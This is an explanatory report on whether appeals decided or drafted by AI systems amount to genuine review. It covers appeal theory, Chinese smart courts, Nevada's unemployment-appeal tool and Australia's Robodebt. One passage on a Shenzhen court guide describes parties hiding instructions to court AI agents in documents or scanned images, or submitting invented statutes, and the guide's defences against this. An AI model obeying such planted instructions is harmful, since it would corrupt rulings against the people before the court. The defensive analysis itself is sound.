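# Whether appeals heard by AI-run forums can count as genuine review

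## What must an appeal do before it counts as review?

In an appeal, a person affected by a decision asks a body with the power to change that decision to look at it again. Courts, benefits agencies, arbitrators (private judges chosen by the parties to a dispute) and the complaints units of online platforms hear appeals, and the word *forum* covers them all. The *first instance* is the stage at which a forum first decides a case.

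Until recently, people made every decision, both at first instance and on appeal. AI systems now filter applicants and triage claims, as Abiri notes in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), and large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can read a case file and draft a judgment. We can therefore imagine, and in places build, an appeal that goes to a machine. Whether that would be a genuine appeal depends on what appeals are for and which features of the reviewer matter, and lawyers had views on both questions long before computers.

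### Hearing a case again, or checking it for error

Suppose Ana loses her warehouse job and claims 1,200 euros of unemployment benefit. The agency's software refuses the claim because her employer's form records that she resigned, and the rules deny benefit to people who resign without good cause. Ana appeals. She says her manager told her not to come back and then had her sign the form.

The reviewer could hear the case afresh (lawyers call this *de novo* review), listening to Ana, perhaps questioning the manager, and deciding whom to believe. Or the reviewer could check the refusal for error, asking whether the agency had evidence for its finding and applied the right rule. The form is evidence, and the agency applied the right rule, so a reviewer who only checks for error may uphold the refusal while privately believing Ana.

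Real systems mostly fall somewhere in between. In *Appeal*, the political scientist Shapiro (1980) described a scale of six steps. At the first, the appeal court holds an entirely new trial and ignores the evidence that the first court heard. At the second, it receives the earlier record, lets the parties add to it freely and reaches its own decision on the whole case. At the third, it does the same but restricts what they may add. At the fourth, it accepts no new evidence and defers heavily to the first court's findings of fact. At the fifth, it may not replace those findings but can order a retrial if a finding was clearly wrong. At the sixth, it considers only questions of law. When Shapiro wrote, the first appeal in many continental European systems was near the new-trial end of the scale, and most American appeals were near the other.

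According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Appeal*, American appeal judges in criminal cases usually defer to the trial court on questions that depend on whether a witness was telling the truth, but look afresh at its statement of the law. The usual reason for deferring is that the trial judge saw the witness and the appeal judges did not. That reason doesn't apply in Ana's case, because the software read a form and saw no witness.

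### What appeals are for

Most lists of what appeals are for begin with correcting mistakes, but that cannot be their only purpose. Shapiro points out that if it were, one appeal would be enough, since a third opinion is no more likely to be just than the second. Yet most systems have several tiers of courts, with a supreme court at the top. In the nearly forty American states with two tiers of appeal, the middle court concentrates on errors and the top court on keeping the law uniform, so that two people with the same facts as Ana get the same answer in different towns.

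An appeal also gives the loser a hearing. Lawyers have long spoken of catharsis, and psychological research supports the idea. Abiri draws on Tom Tyler's research, which found that people accept even adverse decisions more readily when the authority lets them speak, treats them with respect and explains its decision. Ana may take a refusal better from someone who has heard about the conversation with her manager and explained why it did not help her.

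Appeals also affect whoever decided first. In any large hierarchy, the people at the bottom summarise their work for the people above, and summaries can hide failures. An appeal puts one whole case in front of a superior, and the official who handled it cannot know in advance which case that will be. Shapiro compares this to random sampling, but cautions that some kinds of people and cases nearly always produce more appeals than others. An agency's software could misread employers' forms for years if nobody appealed.

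Shapiro's survey also gives reason to doubt that an appeal procedure is good in itself. Rulers with little regard for individual rights have run elaborate ones, because letting people appeal to the top wins their loyalty. In imperial China, the file of a prisoner sentenced to death went up through the provincial courts to the capital, but it is hard to call this process a review of the verdict. As far as Shapiro could tell, the appeal courts never reversed a verdict and only adjusted the penalty. The emperor's representative then granted clemency in a way that looked random to the prisoners.

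### What the reviewer needs

In this report, *genuine review* means a second look by a reviewer able to find the first decision wrong, free to say so, and able to correct it. European human rights law sets out many of the requirements for meeting these conditions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and decades of cases have defined what that means. Most of the following list comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6*, which summarises those cases up to August 2024.

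1. Access to the record. The reviewer sees whatever the first decision-maker relied on. Abiri extends this to material about the AI model itself where the reasons for a decision depend on it.
2. Power over fact and law. The reviewer can examine every question that matters to the dispute, and can look again at the facts on which the person's case rests.
3. Independence. Neither the parties, nor the first decision-maker, nor those in power control the reviewer. The Court's judges ask who appoints the members, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body looks independent.
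4. Impartiality. The reviewer has no stake in the result and has not settled on an answer beforehand.
5. Power to change the outcome. The reviewer can quash the decision and then either replace it or send it back.
6. Reasons. The reviewer gives a specific reply to the arguments that decide the case.

Few forums have all six in full. The Court accepts a first stage that lacks some of them if a later court with "full jurisdiction" can repair the defect. How full the jurisdiction must be is unsettled. In principle the later court must be able to replace the decision on its merits, but the *European Public Law* article *'Full Jurisdiction' Under Article 6 ECHR* finds that the judges tend to accept less in civil cases. A court may also have the power to correct an error and not use it. Every American jurisdiction allows appeal judges to leave a criminal conviction standing despite an error at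 trial if they think the error harmless.

A real dispute much like Ana's depended on these properties. In 1998 Tiga Tsfayo, who lived in London, failed to renew her housing benefit in time and lost £860. To recover it she needed "good cause" for the delay, and she said she had known nothing of the problem until her landlord moved to repossess her flat. Her appeal went to a board of three councillors from the council that would have had to pay part of the money. They disbelieved her because they thought she must have received letters about her council tax, although nobody produced one. The High Court could have overturned a finding that was plainly untenable or had no evidence behind it, but it could not rehear the evidence or judge her honesty for itself. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 because the board was not independent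 and the High Court, though independent, could not decide the central question of whether she was telling the truth.

Only humans dealt with Tsfayo's claim, so having a human reviewer is not enough. The judgment also relies on an earlier case about the same kind of board, decided by an English judge, Mr Justice Moses. He thought that a link between the fact-finder and one of the parties may leave no trace in the written decision, so clear and well-supported reasoning does not show that the decision-maker was unbiased. That caution applies at least as strongly to an LLM, which can produce orderly reasons for almost any result.

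Reasons still matter, because without them the person appealing cannot show a reviewer where the mistake lies. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 27-year-old West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. Her funding from Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes, fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. The court sided with her because the contractor had disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor any rationale for her result.

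### Five ways to hear Ana's appeal

Software made the first decision about Ana, but people, AI, or some combination of the two could handle her challenge to it.

1. A human decides. A tribunal member reads the file, hears Ana and the manager, and rules.
2. AI assists. Software summarises the file and finds similar cases, and the tribunal member weighs the evidence and writes the decision. If the summary leaves out Ana's account of the conversation, the member may never notice the gap.
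3. AI drafts and a human signs. An LLM produces a complete decision, and the member signs it or changes it. How much review Ana gets depends on what the member does before signing. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (*automation bias*), and a long queue of drafts will not help.
4. AI decides, with appeal to a human. An AI system takes Ana's account and issues a binding decision. If she loses, she can go on to a human tribunal member, who hears her as in the all-human arrangement. If she gives up at that point, perhaps because 1,200 euros no longer seems worth the trouble, no human has ever decided her case.
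5. AI decides at every stage. An AI system rules on the appeal, and if Ana objects, another AI system reviews the ruling. That second review is worth little if both systems treat an employer's form as conclusive. Lawyers and engineers alike would worry here about *correlated errors*, mistakes that two decision-makers tend to make on the same cases.

In an *AI-assisted forum*, software researches, recommends or drafts, and a human decides. In an *AI-run forum*, an AI system rather than a human decides each case. The signing arrangement is formally AI-assisted, but if the member signs everything unread, the forum is in effect AI-run.

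Even when AI decides at every stage, people may still set up, audit, correct or replace the forum. This is *system-level oversight*, which differs from *case-level review*, in which a human decides or rehears the individual case. Ana would benefit from system-level oversight but would not get case-level review.

### Legitimacy, and two views of the human reviewer

Suppose Ana loses at the end of the all-AI route. Whether she ought to accept the result is a question of *legitimacy*, a body's right to decide and to expect obedience. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a body has that right. Many social scientists use "legitimacy" to mean this belief. Abiri does so openly, and argues on that basis that an AI system could perform perfectly well and still provoke a crisis of legitimacy.

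People can also regard a policy as legitimate when it is not. Abiri cites work by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021) in which legal form alone, without guarantees of rights or independent courts, made respondents in China see government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. This does not show that legal form made the censorship rightful. Similarly, a survey of whether people like or dislike machine judges is direct evidence of the judges' perceived legitimacy, but only indirect evidence of their actual legitimacy.

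Someone who feels that the all-AI route lacks something could mean one of two things. On the *essential view*, review is legitimate only if a human conducts it, however well a machine would do it. Defenders of this view cite considerations such as dignity and what people owe one another as equals. On the *proxy view*, human review matters only because it tends to bring other properties, such as independence and accountability. Accountability here means that someone identifiable has to explain the decision and faces sanctions or removal for a bad one.

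The board that heard Tsfayo fails under both views, since the essential view makes a human reviewer necessary but not sufficient. A careless AI-run forum also fails under both, though for different reasons. A law that requires a human reviewer fits either view, because legislators may want the human for their own sake or as the most familiar way to secure everything else an appeal needs.

If the proxy view is right, each gain in independence, access to the record or quality of reasons makes an AI-run forum more legitimate, and a good enough one is more legitimate than a weak human tribunal. An official's signature then adds nothing if the official has not read the draft. If the essential view is right, no such gain is ever enough, because a human who reached the same result as the machine, on the same file and for the same reasons, would still have given Ana something the machine could not.

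To test the two views, imagine a forum that has every other property but no human deciding the case. Humans still oversee the system, because removing them might also remove accountability and spoil the comparison. The forum hears Ana, sees the whole file, is independent of the agency, could award her the 1,200 euros, and explains why it believes the manager. A named official answers for its record and can lose their job over it. On the proxy view, Ana's only remaining complaint is that she lost, while the essential view holds that she has not yet had her appeal.

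A defender of the essential view might reply that nobody could build such a forum, because one of the properties on the list, independence, partly requires a human. The European Court of Human Rights treats independence as both a set of institutional arrangements and a judge's state of mind, a resistance to outside pressure that comes from moral integrity. If that state of mind is indispensable, removing the human also removes part of the independence, and the test can't isolate what it was meant to. A defender of the proxy view must then argue that it is the arrangements that protect Ana, and that a judge's integrity matters only for the decisions it produces.

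## How much do China's smart courts leave to the human judge?

Since 2016 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, has directed courts across the country to move their work onto digital platforms and add AI wherever it might help, a programme officials call "building smart courts". Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, consider it arguably the most advanced use of AI in adjudication anywhere. Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, cites a 2023 report on the programme in which over 97 per cent of courts had software that finds similar cases for the judge, 91 per cent had sentencing tools and 98 per cent used generative AI. The last figure is so high for 2023 that the compilers probably counted very modest uses.

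A human judge or a panel of judges gives each judgment in Chinese courts, so they are AI-assisted forums, at least on paper. Many people outside China nevertheless believe that "AI judges" already decide cases there. The internet courts, which opened in Hangzhou in 2017 and in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018, probably encouraged this belief. They hear disputes that arise online, and people file claims, submit evidence and attend hearings through a screen. In 2019 the Beijing court also introduced an animated "AI judge", but its job was to receive litigants and explain procedure. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) lists the Beijing Internet Court among those that built platforms for supervising their judges, which implies that human judges work there.

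The official rule, set out in the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that AI may not decide any case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its output may serve only as a reference, users may decline to use it, and whoever makes the decision remains responsible for it. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated this position in his report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026, saying that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

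The Opinions are guidance, and *China*, a survey of AI in criminal justice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, found no national legislation on AI in court proceedings as of August 2025. In the Opinions, the Supreme People's Court reserves the decision to the judge but also tells courts to build software for most of the work around it, from sorting the file to drafting the judgment. How much the judge really decides depends on what that software does.

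### From filing to judgment

Suppose someone in Ana's position sued her employer in a Chinese city. She could file the claim online, and software would sort her scanned papers, extract the main facts and help to route the case as simple or complex. Even this early stage can affect the outcome. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and court documents, reports complaints from litigants that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unconventional claims. A claim the software rejects may never reach a judge.

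According to Luo, judges must search for similar past cases before they rule, and internal court authorities, rather than the law, often decide what counts as similar. In Inner Mongolia, a program called Faxin Zhitui takes the basic facts from a file and compiles a report of similar cases, relevant legal provisions and other proceedings between the same parties, reportedly drawing on more than 120 million judgments. The compulsory search is hard to reconcile with users' right, under the Opinions, to decline the software.

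The next check comes after the judge drafts a ruling. The high court of Jiangsu province runs a platform that predicts the sentence in a criminal case, compares it with the judge's, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. If the platform predicted 24 months and the judge chose 36, the gap would be half of the predicted sentence. The judge can still impose 36 months. But on the systems Luo studied, a judge who wants to depart from past rulings must first justify the departure to the court's leadership. A judge with several hundred cases a year therefore has a reason to avoid departures, even if nobody forbids them.

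Alerts of this kind can catch mistakes, such as a judge misreading a sentencing range, and they help keep rulings uniform. But they don't catch a mistake that courts have made consistently. If judges across a province have long believed employers' forms over workers' testimony, a judge who does the same triggers no warning, while one who believes the worker may well trigger one.

### Sentencing suggestions in Shanghai

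The best-known of the criminal systems is Shanghai's "206" system, which the city's high court developed with the technology company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised some 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to code. The project at first aimed only to check that each required piece of evidence was in the file. Its designers wanted to reduce wrong verdicts, which they blamed on weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence and differences between the officials who handled cases.

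The system now also recommends sentences to both prosecutors and judges. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, describe software that uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused. By their count, 87 per cent of Chinese criminal cases now use a procedure in which the defendant accepts guilt in return for leniency. In these cases, a prosecutor may show the defendant the predicted sentence and offer to recommend the lower end of the range, so the software can influence the bargain before any judge sees the case.

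Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin found that cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. The software could have improved the recommendations, but prosecutors could also have used it on easier cases, or judges could have consulted the same system and found the same number. If judges did consult the same system, their agreement adds little as a check, because the same software informed both the recommendation and its review.

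Wu and Lin's fieldwork also suggests that once prosecutors have seen a number, they find it very hard to move away from it, even when the facts call for it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Officials can also blame the software, its developer or each other when a sentence turns out to be wrong, which weakens accountability. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecution has used it, which makes its recommendations very hard to challenge on appeal. Prosecutors, by contrast, have had help finding judgments to challenge. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, nine prosecution offices piloted software between December 2022 and June 2023 that searched criminal judgments for possible errors and grounds for reopening them.

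Wu and Lin think procedure could remove much of the risk. They suggest that judges form a view of the case before consulting the software, and that the defence have access to it too.

### LLM drafting in Shenzhen

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced its own LLM, Faxin. Its training data include almost 160 million judicial decisions, laws and academic writing, and data from an internal service that answers court staff's legal questions. According to Practice Source's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work*, a court official argued at the launch that Faxin would help courts apply the law uniformly and would strengthen supervision. Sprick reports that its makers also advertise that it keeps to "a correct political orientation". It is harder to tell how well Faxin knows the law, because nobody has published its results on LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI. Other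 models on that test predicted criminal sentences remarkably well but did much worse when they had to cite specific articles of law or apply them accurately. Newer models may do better, but a hurried judge might sign a draft that has a plausible result and a faulty legal basis.

The courts of Shenzhen, a southern technology hub, have gone furthest with drafting. They launched the first version of their system in 2024, combining the Supreme People's Court's model with their own software. It covers filing, document review, hearings and drafting. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) relays the claim that the system has cut document preparation from an hour to minutes.

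Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court also published workload figures, reported by Zheng (2026) in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. Each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average. The court plans to extend the system to dozens of other cities. The workload figures are the court's own numbers about its own product. They compare one year with another, so they cannot separate the software's effect from changes in staffing or case mix, and the system was already in use in 2024. Most importantly for anyone who might appeal, they measure output, not whether the judgments were right.

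A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year and does nothing but decide cases has about four hours for each of 495 cases, or about two hours and forty minutes for each of 744. That time has to cover reading the file, holding any hearing, deciding, and checking what the software has written. The rise from 495 to 744 cases leaves the judge less time to think about each one unless the software saves at least about eighty minutes of clerical work per case.

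In *How do judges use large language models*, the closest study of how these judges work, Liu and Li (2025) found a regular order of work in Shenzhen. The judge makes an initial decision, the LLM generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last however good the models become, because judges, not machines, answer for the result.

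This order protects the judge from the anchoring that Wu and Lin describe, because the judge decides on a result before the LLM produces anything. However, Liu and Li draw on behavioural research to propose that a judge who reads a fluent argument for a decision already made will become surer of it, so that the software amplifies any errors or biases the judge began with. This is a reasonable worry, but their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence for it.

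Earlier experiments help explain why they expected an effect. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, serving Chinese judges decided a case after exposure to something designed to make them dislike the defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding, and others did not. The dislike had significantly less influence on those who wrote first. Writing reasons seems to give judges a chance to notice that a decision does not hold up, and a judge who leaves the writing to an LLM may lose that chance. Liu told the HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is easy to direct a model to write anything one wants. Judges everywhere probably often reach a result first and find the arguments afterwards, but a judge who has to construct the arguments can still get stuck, and an LLM rarely does.

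If an LLM wrote the reasons after the decision, they may be good reasons but not the judge's own, and whoever hears the appeal may not see the real mistake, such as a ruling based on dislike of the defendant.

Shenzhen's courts know about some of these risks. In May 2026 the Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions issued *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘 2026), a guide to the use of AI agents (software that plans and carries out tasks by itself) in the courts. Meng Tianyi and the same Liu who studied Shenzhen's judges drafted it. They warn that a judge who simply orders an agent to generate a judgment, or hands over the assessment of evidence, in effect creates an automated chain of adjudication. Under their rules the judge must personally settle the evidence, the facts, the law and the result. The software must block requests for "adjudication suggestions" or one-click conclusions,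 and no workflow may skip the steps where a human confirms. If courts elsewhere took the ban on suggestions literally, they would find it difficult to keep sentencing tools like Shanghai's.

The guide also addresses a new threat to courts' independence. A party could hide instructions to the AI in a document or scanned image, or submit invented statutes that the software then treats as real. The guide therefore forbids courts, in principle, to feed raw litigation papers directly to an AI agent.

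### Who supervises the judge

Before 2015, the judge who heard a case in China often did not make the final decision. Court presidents and division chiefs reviewed and signed off draft judgments, and the system was open to corruption and pressure from local officials. Reforms then barred leaders from signing off judgments in cases they had not heard, and made judges answerable for life for their rulings. Leaders kept a duty to supervise four types of sensitive case: group disputes that might affect social stability, difficult cases with a large social impact, cases that might conflict with a ruling of the same or a higher court, and cases with complaints against the judge. According to the research that Papagianneas reviews, the reforms made judges more autonomous but rulings less consistent. Some leaders stopped supervising because they feared being accused of interference.

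Courts turned to software to solve this. Papagianneas examined two platforms that the judiciary promoted as models, one from the high court of Jiangxi province and one from the intermediate court in Yibin. Both scan each new case and send those that fall into the four types to a court leader. The leader chooses a response from a fixed list, and the platform records it. Yibin's platform also records a failure to respond. Depending on the rules, a leader can follow the case's progress, ask the judge to reconsider, refer the case to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee, or, in Yibin, replace the judge.

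Papagianneas argues that these platforms strengthen political supervision because they give the party-state regulated access to the cases it cares about while leaving ordinary ones to be decided by law. His evidence comes from the courts' own rules and reports, so it shows well what the designers intended. As he acknowledges, it cannot show how judges behave. According to Jiangxi's report, some local courts made little use of the platform. Most Chinese cases are routine, and a single judge usually decides them.

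Luo thinks the pressure reaches routine cases too, because the similar-case searches and deviation alerts apply well beyond the four sensitive types. He quotes a provincial high court's summary: "We are moving from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person." Judges in one Jiangsu court described a drafting platform as "multiple-choice justice". Lim and Akdemir's comparison of legal systems broadly supports his view. They argue that transparency about AI is supposed to let the parties contest it in American, British and Australian courts, while in China it makes the judge's work visible to supervisors.

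Defenders of the reforms reasonably compare the software with what came before it. When a division chief phoned a judge, the party who lost because of it had no way of finding out. A higher court can at least examine an intervention that was recorded. The duty to record has made leaders more hesitant to intervene, but researchers also found leaders persuading judges to keep interventions off the record. This is one reason the courts wanted platforms that record automatically. Consistency also matters to a worker whose colleague won on identical facts in the next town, and speed matters to someone waiting for unpaid wages.

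These are real gains, but the reply is stronger on local interference than on independence. A platform that stops local officials from privately pressuring a judge also helps the court's leaders find politically sensitive cases sooner and act on them through approved channels. In those cases, the platforms may well make the judge less independent of those in power.

### What remains of the appeal

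In China an appeal goes to the next court up, which can uphold the ruling, change it or send it back. Luo claims that appeals are losing their meaning because an algorithm now backs the first ruling. This is plausible. If a worker loses because the software found a hundred similar cases that workers lost, appeal judges who run the same search will find the same hundred cases. To rule differently, they would have to go against both the first judge and the search results, and perhaps explain themselves to their own leadership.

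Luo bases the claim on his fieldwork and gives no figures. The obvious measure is the reversal rate, the share of appeals in which the higher court changes the ruling or sends it back. But even a sharp fall after a court adopted the software could mean either that first rulings had improved or that appeal judges had stopped checking them carefully. One could tell which by giving a sample of upheld rulings to experienced judges who work without the software. If they wanted to reverse many of them, that would support Luo's claim.

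Reversals still happen, and Jiangxi built part of its platform to handle them. When a higher court overturns a ruling, the platform notifies the first judge, who is asked to reply, and the higher judge can then respond. If they still disagree, the case goes to a review committee of the high court. According to the Jiangxi report, lower judges were reluctant to object, and higher judges disliked it when they did. Reversals also count against lower courts in performance evaluations, so those courts had reasons to avoid them long before algorithms were introduced.

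The design of the Yibin platform supports Luo's conclusion more firmly, though for a different reason. When the software flags a sufficiently sensitive case in a district court, it can alert the court immediately above, which may then take over supervision and send guidance before the case is decided. The loser would appeal to that same court, whose judges would then be reviewing a result their own court had helped to shape.

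## Who hears the appeal when a machine makes the first decision?

Software refused Ana's claim for unemployment benefit. If a human tribunal member now hears her appeal, her case follows the machine-first design, which many people regard as the obvious way to share work between machines and humans. Software decides every case, and its decision stands unless someone appeals to a human who had no part in it. In a Chinese court, by contrast, the software and the judge work on the same ruling.

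Governments like having software decide first and officials hear the appeals, because most people never contest a decision. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and an official needs an hour to decide each one, which takes 100,000 hours in total. If software takes over and 2 per cent of the people it refuses appeal, officials can spend three hours on each appeal and still use only 6,000 hours. The saving is large whenever few people appeal. Offering a human appeal may also satisfy laws that entitle people to one.

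The American law professor Rebecca Crootof doubts that AI can replace judges. Her paper *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) also sets out the usual case for automation. Human judges need years of training, take time over each case and eventually retire, and hunger or tiredness can change how lenient they are, while algorithms are cheap, fast and comparatively consistent. One of her reasons for doubt applies directly to the machine-first design. Once programmers have translated a rule into code, the rule becomes harder to change, which she calls *lock-in*. When a higher court overturns several rulings on the same point, judges below usually start deciding differently, but software carries on as before until someone rewrites it.

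### Estonia's "robot judge"

The most famous example of a machine making the first decision and a human hearing the appeal is an Estonian system that never existed. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was building an AI judge for small claims, and other outlets repeated the story. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) reported that the justice ministry had officially asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design it. Crootof's article, which relied on Wired, described a system that would handle claims of up to €7,000, starting with contract disputes. An algorithm would analyse the documents that the parties uploaded and reach a decision, which the loser could appeal to a human judge.

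The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (February 2022) calls the Wired article misleading and says that the public sector never had such a project, "or even an ambition" to start one. *Robot judge*, the law firm Ellex's summary of an article by Karl Joonas Kendla, likewise reports that Estonia uses no AI judges and that its constitutional principles reserve judicial decisions to human judges.

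The ministry did plan to automate a more routine procedure, the payment order. Creditors use it for simple money claims, and around half of Estonia's civil cases go through the single courthouse department that handles it. Court officials already had software that generated and sent out all the documents, and nobody had to sign them. In procedures of this kind, a debtor can usually object and have an ordinary court hear the claim, but loses by staying silent. Automating the remaining steps could therefore let a large share of a country's civil cases end without a human deciding them, and it would hardly need AI.

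### Who signs in Abu Dhabi, Los Angeles and Nevada

In several courts and agencies that have recently bought AI systems, the AI prepares every ruling and a human signs it.

Abu Dhabi has announced the most ambitious plan. On 28 September 2026 its Judicial Department launched the first phase of an AI platform that it intends to complete over 18 months. *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, says the first tool analyses certain types of criminal case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, with references to legislation and precedents. The prosecutor or judge makes the final decision and need not follow the recommendation. As in Shanghai, prosecutors and judges share the tool, so their agreement is a weaker check.

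The step is large because the department had made little use of AI before. Six months earlier, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) described a program that copied names and charges into draft criminal judgments, and found only limited reported use of AI by judges. It also found no public legislation or official guidance on whether prosecutors must tell defendants and their lawyers about their use of AI.

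Abu Dhabi's software already acts alone in routine matters. Gulf News lists orders that cancel a travel ban or an arrest warrant as soon as someone pays a fine, and hardly anybody would want to appeal those. But the department also automatically processes requests to open enforcement files in tenancy matters, where the other party may well want to object.

The Los Angeles Superior Court is at an earlier stage. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the court began testing a tool from Learned Hand in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it in civil cases, mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings (provisional rulings that a judge can still change). The court says that it tests the tool only on motions judges have already decided, and that it is months, if not years, from adopting anything like it.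 But its contract, worth roughly $314,000, allows tests on live cases. The court requires disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrites part of a draft apparently need not disclose the AI's role.

The contract also covers motions by convicted people who want a court to reconsider their cases. Two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge who heard them told CalMatters that the tool could generate a tentative decision on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed, and feared that judges would stick to that first answer. Many petitioners write from prison, and the court appoints a lawyer only after finding merit in the petition, so the software would assess these petitions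 before the prisoners had a lawyer to respond. The court and the company deny planning this, though the court confirms that the contract permits it.

Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, replies that anyone can test a machine for bias, which is much harder to do with a judge. That is a good argument for testing, but the company has not yet published its results.

Nevada has gone furthest in using AI on appeals themselves. A state employee called a referee hears appeals against decisions about unemployment benefits. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a new process in which the hearing takes place on Zoom and a system built with Google receives the transcript. The system compares the case with earlier ones and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. The referee checks the recommendation and signs the ruling.

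The agency had hoped to start in 2024. During testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents from a hearing, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, which AP (2026) carried on 10 March. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says his staff have fixed both faults. The article put the launch a few weeks away, and a later opinion column, *Wrong answers, faster*, by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the system as already in use. The agency does not need a claimant's consent to use it.

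If Ana lived in Nevada, her referee would be the only one to see her and her manager give evidence, but would start from a ruling that software had written based on the transcript.

The tool also saves less time than its speed suggests. Officials say it can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone takes between ten minutes and several hours. But the agency expects the human check to add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. The simplest appeals would therefore take longer than before. The savings come from complicated appeals, where the referee now has at most half an hour to notice something that might once have emerged only after hours of work. The backlog that prompted the project, more than 10,000 appeals in 2024, had subsided before the tool was ready.

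Driscoll predicts that referees will defer to the drafts, because anyone who keeps rejecting them will slow down a process the agency built for speed. He has no data from Nevada, but the agency could easily collect some. Its contract requires state workers to judge the system's decision correct nine times out of ten. If the system only just meets that standard, a referee who receives 500 drafts should find about 50 to correct, and one who corrects only five is probably signing dozens of wrong rulings.

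### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used a national automated scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Human tribunal members heard appeals against the scheme's decisions. The most useful account of those appeals is *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), by the judge Emilios Kyrou.

The scheme used only arithmetic, not AI in today's sense. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals for longer periods. The software divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread the A$13,000 total over 26 fortnights and calculate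 that the student had failed to report A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

Officials had compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt, but a compliance officer investigated the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, often questioning the person and the employer. Under Robodebt, the software sent people the figure and they had to disprove it. If they did not reply, or their explanation did not satisfy the department, it raised a debt and usually added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". It could then take the money from their benefits or tax refunds, or send debt collectors. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

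People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where a member looked at the case afresh in a private hearing. Between 2016 and 2022, members at this first tier questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so the method failed roughly four times out of five when a human examined it. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific questions of law. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

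Carney's ruling cancelled one debt, but the software went on raising others, partly because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The second tier usually did publish, but claimants who had won had no reason to appeal to it, and the department never appealed. Carney told InDaily (2023) that in his long experience the department "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened an important policy. Its lawyers reviewed the decisions against it and found no legal error to challenge. In May 2018, one recommendation against appealing included a warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

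Because some of the tribunal's members had accepted averaging, the department also felt free to ignore those who had not, and it did not tell the tribunal about the adverse rulings in later cases. The head of the department never heard about them. A manager of its appeals branch told the public inquiry that nobody could read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, even in a branch of 400 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, though the staff had other work.

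The scheme ended only after a case reached the Federal Court in late 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and several people had taken their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts. Broader counts by ministers put the number of victims at 433,000 or more than 500,000. In a 2021 judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's rulings or appealing them to a court that could settle the question.

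A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reached similar conclusions in its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times (2023), describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also lists the tribunal among several institutions that failed to hinder the scheme. A sealed chapter referred people for further investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports on six of them.

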